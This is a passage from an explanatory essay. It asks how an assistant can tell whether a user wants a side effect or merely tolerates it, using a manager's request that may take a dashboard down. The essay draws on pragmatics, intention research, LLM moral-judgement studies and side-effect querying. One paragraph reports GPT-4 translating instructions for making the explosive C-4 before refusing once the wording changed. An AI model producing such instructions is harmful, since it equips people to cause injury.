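The products add up to 0.279, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The chance that she tolerates the outage rises from 60% to 86%, while the chance that she wants it falls from 2% to 0.4%.

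Much of that confidence comes from the probabilities assigned before she wrote anything. If the four attitudes had started out equally likely, the same phrase would have raised the probability of tolerance to only 62%, and the probability that she wants the outage would be 8%. An assistant that has worked for this manager for a year, or knows that the company has a night shift, will therefore learn more from the phrase than one that knows nothing about her. The assistant also needs a fair idea of how she writes because, as Sumers and colleagues point out, a listener who is wrong about the speaker will draw the wrong inferences.

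### Learning preferences from instructions

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) applied the model to booking flights in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. A customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" may be choosing the most expensive flight on the list. An assistant that looks only at her choice may conclude that she likes JetBlue and high prices. Her wording suggests that she cared about the airline, but it doesn't show how she feels about the price. She may prefer cheap flights and have merely accepted the price of this one.

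Their speaker chooses words for two purposes:

S₁(*u* | *w*) = α × P(*u* | the flight she wants now) + (1 − α) × P(*u* | her general preferences)

The first part covers words that pick out a flight from the current list, and the second covers words that describe her tastes. In the experiments, α was 0.5. To collect data, the researchers paired online workers and gave one worker in each pair hidden preferences about eight features of a flight, such as airline, price and number of stops. That worker described the flight she wanted in her own words, and her partner tried to book it and to guess her choice in later rounds. The pairs produced 2,568 messages in 813 games.

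The researchers then tested whether a program that had read the messages could pick the customer's best flight from new sets of three. It succeeded 59.1% of the time when it used both parts of the formula, 57.8% when it used only the words about general preferences, and 52.8% when it used only the chosen flights. Random guessing would score 33%. Knowing three of the eight preferences perfectly would score about 60%, so the program had learned something useful about what the customer wanted, but far from everything. The test was also easier than the task most assistants face, because it used the 91 games in which the two players had understood each other best.

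One remaining difficulty was that a customer who writes "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue or may only be using the name to identify a flight. The manager's "for an hour" is similarly ambiguous because it may be a limit or only an estimate.

Sumers and colleagues studied a different uncertainty, about how far ahead the speaker is thinking. In their experiment, 99 people played guides who advised tourists on picking mushrooms. A guide could give an instruction, such as telling the tourist to pick the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as saying that spots are worth one point. Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit only the patch in front of them, and descriptions to tourists who would go on to patches the guide couldn't see.

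A program then inferred the mushrooms' values from the 2,772 pieces of advice and chose mushrooms in new patches. It averaged 0.79 points when it took the advice literally and 0.94 when it reasoned about the guide and treated her planning horizon as unknown. Versions that assumed a fixed horizon averaged 0.83 and 0.91. A version given the true horizon averaged 0.93, slightly less than the one that inferred it, because people didn't behave exactly as the theory predicted even when the researchers controlled their situation.

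The companion paper *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) found that a listener that assumed a longer horizon than the speaker intended did worse than a literal one. The manager's assistant could make the same mistake. She accepted a dashboard outage tonight, when a regulator was waiting for the report. An assistant that inferred nothing from this would serve her better than one that concluded she generally ranks reports above the dashboard and took the dashboard down every night from then on.

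In newer systems, a language model supplies the probabilities. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes one by Qiu and colleagues in which a language model proposes several things to say, and separate calls to the model estimate how well each fits the context. The system uses the theory to choose its own words, so inferring a person's wishes from her words requires applying the same method in reverse.

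### When the speaker has something to hide

Speakers in both experiments had good reason to make themselves understood. Players in the flight game earned points when their partner guessed correctly, and the guides wanted to help the tourists. Sumers and colleagues found that people were more honest than their theory required. A guide who cared only about the tourist's score would sometimes have exaggerated a feature's value, but people regularly chose the true description even when exaggerating would have worked better.

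The manager who secretly wants to know whether anyone would miss the dashboard is less open. Suppose that 40% of managers like her would use "even if" as cover, instead of 5%. The product in the first row of the table rises from 0.001 to 0.008, and the probability that the sender wants the outage rises from 0.4% to 2.8%. The probability of tolerance drops only to 84%. But the phrase no longer helps to tell these two managers apart, because both use it equally often. Tolerance is still 30 times as likely as a hidden wish only because that was the ratio before the assistant read the message.

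Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee explained in *The Logic of Indirect Speech* (2008) why people hint. A driver stopped for speeding wants to bribe the police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. If he offers money openly, a corrupt officer lets him go and an honest one arrests him. If he offers nothing, either officer gives him a ticket. If he wonders aloud whether they could settle the matter on the spot, a corrupt officer takes the hint and lets him go, while an honest one can't prove it was a bribe and just writes the ticket. Hinting is the driver's best choice as long as he can plausibly deny what he meant.

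Pinker and his co-authors argue that deniability helps even when the hearer is almost sure what is meant. Third parties may be less sure, and once something is said openly, neither side can pretend it was never said. The manager has a similar reason to be indirect. Her assistant probably keeps a log, and if the night shift reads it, "even if the dashboard goes down" will look much better than "take the dashboard down and see who complains".

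However, her hint is less likely to work than the driver's. A corrupt officer is looking for an offer, but a conscientious assistant that reads "even if" will try to keep the dashboard up. She would do better with a hint that discouraged the effort, such as "don't go to any trouble over the dashboard", so 40% is probably too high for "even if".

Even at 40%, the assistant shouldn't act on the suspicion. With the earlier illustrative values, an outage is worth 4 to a manager who wants it and −3 to one who tolerates it or would have needed it only if the report couldn't be finished otherwise. Causing an outage when the report can be ready without one has an expected value of about −2.5, and would be worthwhile only if roughly a third of all managers wanted outages.

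*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) warns that systems which infer unstated wants may infer more than users meant to disclose, and that their responses may seem presumptuous or manipulative. For example, if an assistant replied "I gather you want the dashboard to fail" to managers who wrote "even if", it would insult most of them, who merely accept that outcome, and expose any who did want it.

### The chairman and the environment

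The best-known experiment on how people judge side effects suggests that they treat good and bad ones differently. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. When Knobe asked whether the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said yes.

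Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman again says he doesn't care, and the environment improves. Only 23% of them said he had helped it intentionally. In both stories he knew what would happen and cared only about profit. By the counterfactual test, the effect on the environment was a side effect both times.

Knobe concluded that moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. On this view, people who answer yes are using the word "intentionally" correctly, and it does not mean "because he wanted to".

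A second explanation is that people are angry with the chairman, want to hold him responsible, and say whatever supports that. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman suggested a third, based on implicature. Saying that he did not harm the environment intentionally would sound like excusing him, so people avoid saying it even if they think it is true. On both accounts the usual answer misrepresents the chairman's state of mind, but on the third, people know that it does.

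Edouard Machery's proposal is the closest to the manager's case. He argued that people regard costs as incurred intentionally for the sake of a benefit, whether or not morality is involved. In his example, a man orders a large smoothie and learns that the price has gone up by a dollar. Nearly everyone says that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. If he learns instead that the drink comes in a free commemorative cup, fewer than half say that he obtained the cup intentionally. The obvious objection is that paying is a means of getting a smoothie, while the chairman doesn't make profits by means of pollution. If Machery is right, people will call almost any tolerated cost intentional, including the outage.

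Hugh McCann found in 2005 that fewer people would say the chairman had the *intention* of harming the environment than that he harmed it *intentionally*. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, notes some debate about how far the effect is real. He adds that people's stated judgements about intention may come from different mental processes than the unconscious ones that guide their moral reactions.

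Those unconscious judgements seem to respond to the difference between means and side effects. In many studies, most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Most disapprove of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it. The usual explanation is that the death is part of the plan only in the second case. Fitzpatrick points out that the problem of closeness arises here too, because the person who pushes the man needs only his body to stop the trolley, not his death. If people condemn the push because they think the harm is intended, they must be using a loose definition of intention.

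This affects how an assistant should learn from human opinion. Suppose researchers showed people the manager's request, told them that the outage had delayed three ambulances, and asked whether she took the dashboard down intentionally. Many would probably say yes. An assistant trained on those answers might learn to treat outages as one of her goals, though she would much rather have avoided them. It would be much safer to ask people whether she would have been pleased if the dashboard had stayed up.

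### Inferring intention from a choice

People can also judge what somebody wants from what she does. Max Kleiman-Weiner, Tobias Gerstenberg, Sydney Levine and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled this in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015), using an influence diagram that links the available actions to their outcomes and the outcomes to the value the person places on them. An observer who assumes that she chose sensibly can infer those values from her action, then identify the outcomes she intended, which are the ones that made a difference to her choice. The researchers used the model to explain people's judgements of intention and permissibility in familiar and new trolley problems.

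The reasoning is the same as in the rational speech act model, with actions in place of words. Suppose the manager can have the report run at three o'clock with an outage or at five without one, both in time for six, and she picks three o'clock. If she chooses by a rule like the one in step 2, with β = 1 and the earlier illustrative values, a manager who wants the outage gains 4 by picking the three o'clock run and picks it 98% of the time. One who tolerates the outage loses 3 by picking that run and picks it 5% of the time, presumably by mistake. An indifferent manager picks it half the time.

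If the assistant had already read her "even if", this choice would raise the probability that she wants the outage from 0.4% to 3.5%. The probability that she merely tolerates it would fall from 86% to 41%, and the probability that she is indifferent would rise from 11% to 54%. One odd choice is mostly evidence that she doesn't mind, because indifferent managers were much more common at the start than managers who want an outage. If she kept choosing outages every night, the hidden wish would become the better explanation. But the calculation assumes that she has no other reason to prefer three o'clock. If she wants two spare hours in case the first run fails, picking three is little evidence of her attitude to the dashboard.

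### Language models on means and side effects

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, gave language models 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers. They recorded five factors in each, including whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Twenty-five people said whether the action in each story was permissible, and the researchers used their answers to sort the stories into yes, no and ambiguous. GPT-4, the best of the models, agreed with people on 41.9% of the stories, less than the 47% (29 of 62) that a program would match by always answering "ambiguous". It did better on the clear cases. The test also measured what the models approved of, which doesn't necessarily depend on what they thought the person in the story wanted.

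Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) asked about intention directly in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They had GPT-4 fill in templates to produce 50 scenarios, each in eight versions. The versions varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the person acted or failed to prevent it. In one scenario, an architect renovates a park, and residents temporarily lose the use of it. A hundred people rated a selection of mild cases, as did GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

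People rated intention only 0.19 points higher when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect. Whether the harm was avoidable made a larger difference, 0.33 points. This makes sense, because going ahead with a plan is no sign of wanting a harm that would have happened anyway. The two models showed the same pattern on average, but their ratings of intention matched people's less closely than their ratings of permissibility did, because they often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating. The lowest rating is arguably right for Noor, who doesn't want to disappoint anybody.

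The scenarios may also have blurred the distinction between means and side effects that they were meant to test. In the version labelled "means", the text says that the renovation requires depriving residents of the park "as a means to" improving it. But the residents' disappointment does not help improve the park, and if the builders could work around visitors, Noor would presumably be happy to let them in. A reader who ignored the label and thought about the causes might well call the harm a side effect. GPT-4 also could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions together, so the researchers had it write them separately.

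*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) is the most direct test for Knobe's asymmetry in language models. The researchers used 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a beneficial one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring, and the model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. They tested each model both as a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and after fine-tuning, the further training that makes it follow instructions and answer as people would like. They collected 283 answers per story from each version and compared the averages with those of 22 people in a study by Zucchelli and colleagues.

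| Who answered | Harmful side effects | Beneficial side effects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
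| Gemma 2 27B, base | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

The asymmetry was small in these base models and much larger after fine-tuning. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the base models picked up a weak form of it from human writing, and that training them to give consistent, agreeable judgements amplified it. They also reduced it by replacing the signals in one layer of a fine-tuned model, as it read a story, with those from the base model. With the best layer, the difference fell to zero in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in the smaller Gemma, while scores on general tests dropped by only about a point.

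The base models' averages lie near the middle of the scale for both kinds of story. This could be because the models hardly understood the question, rather than because they judged intention fairly. If so, replacing a layer may have removed the asymmetry by making the model less responsive to what the story said about Bill.

Three of the four fine-tuned models rated the intentionality of beneficial side effects above 6, while people rated it 4.47. These models tended to overrate how intentional foreseen effects were, whether good or bad. The same error would be a problem in the manager's assistant, which has to recognise that she can foresee an outage without intending it.

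Raimondi and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Fränken and colleagues, whose models often gave the lowest rating. But the two studies used different models and asked different questions. Fränken and colleagues asked whether the person intended the bad outcome, while Raimondi and colleagues asked whether he caused it intentionally. People also answer these two questions differently, so a test that uses only one of them can easily give the wrong impression of a model.

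### What the 2026 tests add

The models in these studies are old or small, and few newer tests examine how well models infer wants. *PragReST* (2026) states that language models still struggle to work out what speakers leave unsaid, but the studies it cites date from 2023 to 2025. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports that some studies find this ability in language models while others find large gaps.

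The most relevant test of recent models concerns belief. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used 200 everyday statements to build sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," and gave them to 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Such a sentence could be true, since it may be raining without the speaker knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained that people who assert something imply that they believe it.

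The models mostly identified the sentences as odd, even when the researchers reworded them. The oddness should disappear if the speaker is a pupil reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, because she isn't vouching for it. In that case, the models accepted the sentence far more often, by 40 percentage points when they answered immediately and 53 when they wrote out their reasoning first.

Zheng and colleagues then used the rational speech act model to find out how the models reached these judgements. They asked each model how likely a speaker would be to use the sentence in each of 12 situations, which gives its version of S₁. Separately, they asked which situations a speaker who used the sentence might be in, which gives its version of L₁. If a model interprets the sentence by modelling speakers, its two sets of answers should be consistent with each other.

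The models' judgments about what a speaker would say often didn't match how they interpreted the same sentence. In one example, a speaker has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most models indicated that she would never say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", and would say that it isn't safe. Yet when given a sentence of that form to interpret, the same models accepted her situation as a possible explanation. Of the situations in which a model indicated that a speaker would never use the sentence, it accepted between 2% and 34% as explanations, depending on the model family. The range was 27% to 58% when the models reasoned first. Their written reasoning often named Moore or applied a rule about assertion, so the researchers conclude that the models had learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences.

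Part of the mismatch may come from sorting the answers into possible and impossible. In the first worked example, only 5% of the managers who want the outage write "even if", which a researcher might round to never. But if every other kind of manager wrote it even more rarely, the best explanation for the phrase would still be that the manager wants the outage. A perfectly consistent listener could therefore accept a situation in which the speaker hardly ever uses the sentence. This could account for some of the errors, though probably not for their sharp increase when the models reasoned.

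The method would suit the manager's request well. A researcher could ask a model how likely managers with each attitude are to write "even if the dashboard goes down", and separately ask what attitude the phrase suggests. A model that has only learned that "even if" introduces something unwelcome would do well on the usual request but fail on unusual ones. For example, it would misread a manager who writes "even if the dashboard goes down for just ten minutes" because she is looking for an excuse to run the job.

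*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to studying wants. It compares models' judgements of responsibility with people's, and tests whether ideas such as intention and foreknowledge can be found in a model's internal signals and whether changing those signals changes the answer. It starts from the principle that a deliberate act doesn't by itself show an intention to harm. But like the earlier studies, it is about assigning blame to someone in a scenario.

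### Judging a stranger and reading a principal

Judging a person in a story is a different task from working out what one's own principal wants, so success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second. The story about Bill states what he knew, what he was trying to do and that he didn't care about the babies, so the reader only has to decide whether to call what he did intentional. An assistant with a one-line message has to find out what the manager knows, is trying to do and cares about. Once it has those facts, it hardly matters whether the word "intentional" applies.

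The two tasks also have different standards for a correct answer. The experiments use human judgement as the standard, so a model gets credit for sharing people's tendency to call harmful side effects intentional. An assistant is correct only if it identifies what the manager herself wants, and many people could agree about that and still be wrong. They would also be judging after the damage was done, when people naturally assign blame, whereas the assistant reads her message while the outage can still be avoided.

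*Doing Things with Words* (2025) takes a step towards the second task by connecting understanding to action. It gives a language model a possible indirect request, such as "Can you open the window?", and asks what the listener would most probably do. But on an ordinary night, an assistant that switches off the dashboard because the manager wants it off may do the same thing as one that lets it fail because she will put up with that. To tell these assistants apart, the test would have to include a night when the report can be finished with the dashboard still running.

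No published test appears to do this with current models. Researchers could model one on the flight-booking game by giving each writer a private attitude to the outage, with a payment that depends on it, and letting her write the request in her own words. People and language models would then read the message and choose a run, and the researchers would score them by what the writer gained or lost. Some writers should also have a reason to hide their attitude, because a test with only candid writers can't show how readers handle hints.

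## Questions that tell an end from an accepted cost

If the wording of a request doesn't show whether the manager wants the outage or merely accepts it, the assistant can ask her. But "Is an hour's outage acceptable?" won't settle it, because managers with different attitudes would give the same answer. The manager who secretly wants to know whether anyone would miss the dashboard says yes, because she wants the outage. The manager who needs the database unlocked also says yes, as does the one whose staff all arrive at nine, and the one who has a night shift but has decided that the report matters more. Only the manager whose dashboard serves ambulances says no.

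That "no" could prevent a disaster, so the question is worth asking when an outage might be dangerous. But a "yes" only gives the assistant permission. If the report turns out not to need an outage, the assistant still doesn't know whether to cause one, prevent one or ignore the matter.

### Five questions and the answers to expect

The table shows how managers with each attitude would answer this question and four others if they were honest and understood the job. The manager who needs the outage as a means is assumed to dislike it in itself.

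| Question | End | Means | Indifference | Tolerated cost | Ruling the task out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is an hour's outage acceptable?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "If I can finish by six with the dashboard up, would you prefer that?" | No | Yes | No preference | Yes | Yes |
| "Does the outage help to get the report done?" | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| "How much longer would you wait to avoid it?" | Not at all | A while, if there is another method | Not at all | A while | As long as it takes |
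| "What is the outage for?" | "To see who complains" | "To free the database" | "Nothing" | "Nothing, it just happens" | "Nothing, and don't do it" |

The first three questions together distinguish all the managers, though no single question does. The question about finishing with the dashboard up identifies the manager who wants the outage and the one who is indifferent. Asking whether the outage helps identifies the one who needs it as a means. The remaining two managers differ only on whether an outage is acceptable.

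When the assistant asks a manager which outcome she prefers, it has to promise the same report at the same hour either way. Otherwise, she may reject the gentler run because she suspects it is less reliable, even if she hates outages.

The question about whether the outage helps is partly technical, and the assistant may know the answer better than she does. Her reply is still useful because it shows what she believes. If she wrongly thinks the job can't start until the dashboard is off, the assistant should correct her and then ask which outcome she prefers.

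Her answer to the question about waiting also shows how much she dislikes the outage. Suppose, as before, that an hour's outage is a loss of 3 to the manager with the night shift, and that each minute of delay is a loss of 0.1. She would wait up to 30 minutes to avoid the outage. An assistant that knows her loss per minute can multiply it by 30 to get the loss of 3.

Asking a manager how much delay she would accept fails if a regulator won't take the report after six. She will say "not at all" whether or not she cares about what the delay would achieve. Asking whether she would wait from three until six is no better if she has no use for the report before six, because she would then wait to avoid even a trivial nuisance. The assistant can instead ask how much she would pay for extra computing or for an hour of an engineer's time.

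"What is the outage for?" doesn't suggest an answer, so it can bring out a purpose the assistant would never have guessed. However, it presupposes that the outage has a purpose. A cooperative manager may invent one, such as saving money, and the assistant may then protect an outage nobody wanted. "Why did you mention the dashboard?" is safer because the manager can answer it without giving the outage a purpose.

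### An outage that will not come away from the job

The condition "If I can finish by six with the dashboard up" is impossible to meet if the job needs exclusive use of a database that the dashboard can't run without. Her answer will then depend on her guess about what the assistant means. Asking whether the outage helps is no clearer, because the answer depends on what she counts as the outage.

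The assistant should ask about the parts it can separate. "Shall I leave last night's figures on the page while the job runs?" gives the manager a real choice. The manager with the night shift will be grateful, the indifferent one will say not to bother, and the one who wants to see who complains will say no. If every run causes an outage, waiting can't prevent it but can shift it to a time when fewer people are looking, so the assistant can still ask whether she would wait until five.

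### Several reasons at once

A manager can want an outage for one reason and dislike it for another. Suppose she values a test of the dashboard at 4 and counts the trouble to her night shift as a loss of 3. If the assistant asks whether she would prefer the dashboard to stay up, she says no, because the outage is worth 1 to her on balance. An assistant that concluded only that she wants outages wouldn't warn the night shift.

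Asking what the outage is for works better here. If she says she wants to know whether anyone uses the dashboard, the assistant can offer to count page visits in the server log. That gives her most of the information without disrupting the night shift.

The definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* covers mixed motives too. In its formal version, Ward and colleagues compare the plan an agent follows, π, with an alternative, π′. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

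E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π)

and no smaller set would do. E(U) is the expected value of the result to the agent.

Suppose the job requires overtime that costs the manager 12, the report is worth 10 to her, and the outage is worth 4 as a test. Running the job is then worth 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. Doing nothing would be worth 10 if she were guaranteed the report, or 4 if she were guaranteed the outage. Both are more than 2, so she intends both the report and the outage, although she wouldn't have paid for the overtime to get only one of them.

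This manager could easily mislead an assistant that asks, "If you already had the report, would you still want the job to run?" She says no, because the test isn't worth 12. The manager with the night shift also says no, because she wants the job only for the report. The question about finishing with the dashboard up tells the two managers apart. Without an outage, the job is worth −2 to the manager with mixed motives, so she would cancel it.

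### Testing a system and questioning a person

The inequality refers to what an agent believes and values, which an observer usually can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition based on behaviour. The observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. If so, the agent was acting for the sake of that outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree when the agent always responds optimally to changes and switches plans only when it gains by doing so.

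One example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a program trained by trial and error has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the program instead, it still went on to the end, so collecting the coin wasn't its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

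The researchers also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. GPT-4 had therefore intended, by the behavioural definition, to get the user medical help.

A language model may phrase the same advice in many ways, so it is hard to judge whether its answer has really changed. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions for this reason in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They counted a model as intending to help only if it chose a helpful option and then, after they fixed that option's outcome, chose a different helpful one. They looked for consistent switching over many questions, because a model that answers at random also changes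 its answers.

An assistant can borrow the idea of fixing one outcome and seeing whether the reason for the task survives, but it can borrow the rest of the procedure less easily. Researchers can restart a model from the same point as often as they like, with one sentence changed, but the manager remembers the previous question and wonders why the assistant is asking again. She also only predicts what she would do, and people don't always respond to changes in the best possible way, so the proof doesn't apply to her. But she can explain her answer. If she says, "I'd cancel, because a live dashboard means the job has crashed," the assistant learns which other beliefs she changed along with her belief about the outage.

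Ward and colleagues found a further difficulty when GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once they added that the user already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. They suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the sentence did more than tell GPT-4 that the outcome was already settled. The assistant's questions can similarly alert the manager to something new. She may not have known that the dashboard might go down until the assistant asked whether she would prefer it to stay up.

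### A manager who has never considered the outage

If she hasn't thought about the outage before, she has to work out her answer on the spot, and it may depend on how the assistant asks. In a well-known example called preference reversal, many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet when asked what each is worth. Their two answers probably don't come from one settled ranking.

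Research on consumers suggests the same. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) for the claim that people discover what they would accept only when they see concrete options. The paper also describes DiscoverLLM, a system whose simulated users form clearer wishes as a model shows them possibilities. Its developers found that asking fails when users don't yet know what they want. Because those users were simulated, this finding illustrates the claim more than it supports it.

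"How much longer would you wait?" is probably the weakest question in the table for such a manager, because she would have to put a number on something she learned about a moment ago. Asking what the outage is for will only puzzle her. The assistant should first tell her what the outage involves, for example that six people on the night shift will see a blank page, and then let her choose between two runs.

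The assistant can check the user's answer by asking the question in another form. Suppose she chooses the run that keeps the dashboard up, but then says she wouldn't spend a dollar of computing to keep it up. Either avoiding the outage is worth less than a dollar to her, or she hasn't made up her mind. If she later remarks that the night shift would be furious, she hasn't made up her mind, and the assistant should rely on neither answer.

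### Agreeing with whatever the assistant asks

People also tend to say yes, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) note that more than five decades of research had documented the bias it causes in agree/disagree questions. They suggest this may be a reason to prefer answer options written for the particular question. For example, a survey can ask people whether their health is good, fair or poor, instead of whether they agree that it is good.

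The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* reports that Olson and her colleagues compared agree/disagree answers with a self-description scale on the same questions. The self-description scale produced more varied answers, and fewer people chose the same answer repeatedly. The researchers took this as a sign that the scale helped reduce acquiescence, though they didn't attribute every difference between the two scales to acquiescence.

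One way to detect the bias is to give some people a yes–no question and others its opposite. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* discusses experiments that used this method and found that acquiescence inflated the number of people who seemed to believe conspiracy theories. It traces one relationship in the original data to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, so some of the yeses in cheap online surveys come from people who aren't taking them seriously. A manager who wants her report by six has more reason to pay attention, but she may be in a hurry.

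The two questions must be opposites. A manager who says yes to both "Is an outage acceptable?" and "Would you rather avoid one?" may tolerate an outage without wanting one. If she says yes to "Would you rather have the dashboard up?" and, a week later, to "Would you rather have it down?", she may be agreeing out of habit, unless her circumstances have changed.

"If I can finish by six with the dashboard up, would you prefer that?" also invites a yes. Suppose that 60 managers in a group tolerate the outage, 30 are indifferent, and half of the indifferent ones say yes to be agreeable. Then 15 of the 75 yeses, or 20%, are misleading. The assistant could ask, "Would you rather have the dashboard up, down, or doesn't it matter?" If only three of the indifferent managers now choose "up", the share falls to 3 in 63, or about 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

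The same tendency is more dangerous when the assistant asks whether an outage is acceptable, because an automatic yes from the manager with the ambulance service would be disastrous. If the assistant can ask only one yes–no question, it should ask, "Does anyone need the dashboard between four and five?" A careless yes to that would lead only to unnecessary caution.

### A manager with a reason to hide the answer

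The manager who is secretly testing the dashboard can answer most of the questions without giving herself away. She can say that an outage is acceptable and that she can't wait a minute past six. If the assistant asks what the outage is for, she can say it isn't for anything. She can even claim that the outage speeds up the report.

Pretending is harder for her when the assistant will act on her answer. If it offers to finish by six with the dashboard up and she pretends to be pleased, she loses her test. To keep the test, she has to turn down a clear improvement or say it isn't worth the trouble. The assistant can remove that excuse by adding that both runs are equally easy. If she still insists on the outage, that is strong evidence that she wants the outage itself.

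The same addition helps when a manager is hiding her dislike out of politeness. She may have said "I don't mind" because she thought keeping the dashboard up meant extra work for somebody. Once she knows it doesn't, she can ask for it without feeling demanding. It may also help to ask in private. A manager might admit to her assistant that she wants to know who complains, but not in a channel the night shift can read.

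### Choosing which side effects to ask about

The report job may also slow down email, delay a backup and fill a disk with temporary files. A user won't want to answer five questions about each of these. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a method for choosing which side effects to ask about. The robot in the paper divides the things it could change into "free" ones, which it may change, "locked" ones, which it must not, and unknown ones, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise.

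In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. If the carpet is locked, the robot can go through an open door, push one of two boxes aside and open another door, or walk around all the boxes and open that door. The building also contains a third box and a third door.

The robot first finds out which of these matter. It plans as if it were allowed to change everything it is unsure about. The best route dirties the carpet, so the robot puts the carpet on a list. It then treats the carpet as off limits, plans again, and adds the box and the door that the new route would change. It repeats this with different combinations of items off limits until no new items turn up. None of the best routes affects the third box or the third door, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

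If the user will answer only one message about a few items, the robot has to choose which of the remaining items to ask about. For each possible question, it considers the different wishes the user might have and calculates the most it could lose by not asking a different question. This loss is the question's worst-case regret, and the robot picks the question for which it is smallest.

For example, suppose a full-speed run is worth 10 but takes the dashboard down, a run on another server is worth 8 but delays the backup, and a run that disturbs nothing is worth 4 because it leaves out some figures. The assistant may ask about only one side effect. If it asks about the backup and the manager says no, but she would have allowed the outage, it gets 4 instead of 10, a regret of 6. If it asks about the dashboard and she says no, but she would have allowed the backup delay, it gets 4 instead of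 8, a regret of 4. It therefore asks about the dashboard, because the possible regret is smaller.

This rule ignores how likely each answer is. If the assistant thinks there is a 5% chance she will allow the outage and a 90% chance she will allow the delay, asking about the dashboard improves the result by 0.3 on average, and asking about the backup by 3.6. Zhang, Durfee and Singh also tried a version with probabilities, where their method still beat a simpler greedy rule except when a yes was very likely or very unlikely. In their main experiment, with 1,500 random arrangements of ten carpets, the method's advantage was greatest when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few.

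Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the answers to other questions. For example, the boxes matter only if the robot may open the door behind them. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), which tests how well language models gather facts from people before making a plan, therefore calculates the regret for each hidden fact twice, once for an agent that knows only the written records and once for an agent that knows every other hidden fact.

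When the robot doesn't know of any permitted way to finish, it has to find out whether one exists. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot asks about one item at a time until it finds a permitted plan or shows that there is none. Suppose there are two ways to produce the report. Both take the dashboard down, but one also slows email and the other also delays the backup. The manager has a 50% chance of allowing the outage and a 60% chance of allowing each of the others. Starting with the dashboard takes 1.7 questions on average, because a no rules out both plans. Asking about email first, then the backup if the manager says no to slowing email, and the dashboard last takes 2.24, even though email and the backup are each more likely to get a yes.

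In both papers, the user says only whether the robot may change something. A robot told that it may dirty the carpet will do so to save a single step, because its plan puts no value on a clean carpet. It can't tell a user who tolerates a dirty carpet from one who doesn't care, and it would never find out that a user wanted the carpet dirty. The 2018 paper suggests a finer permission, in which the robot may open a door if it closes it by the end. The manager could likewise allow an outage as long as the dashboard is back by five. But to record that she dislikes the outage, the assistant would need to give it a penalty in the plan, and the question about waiting is one way to estimate that penalty.

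### Showing her a whole plan

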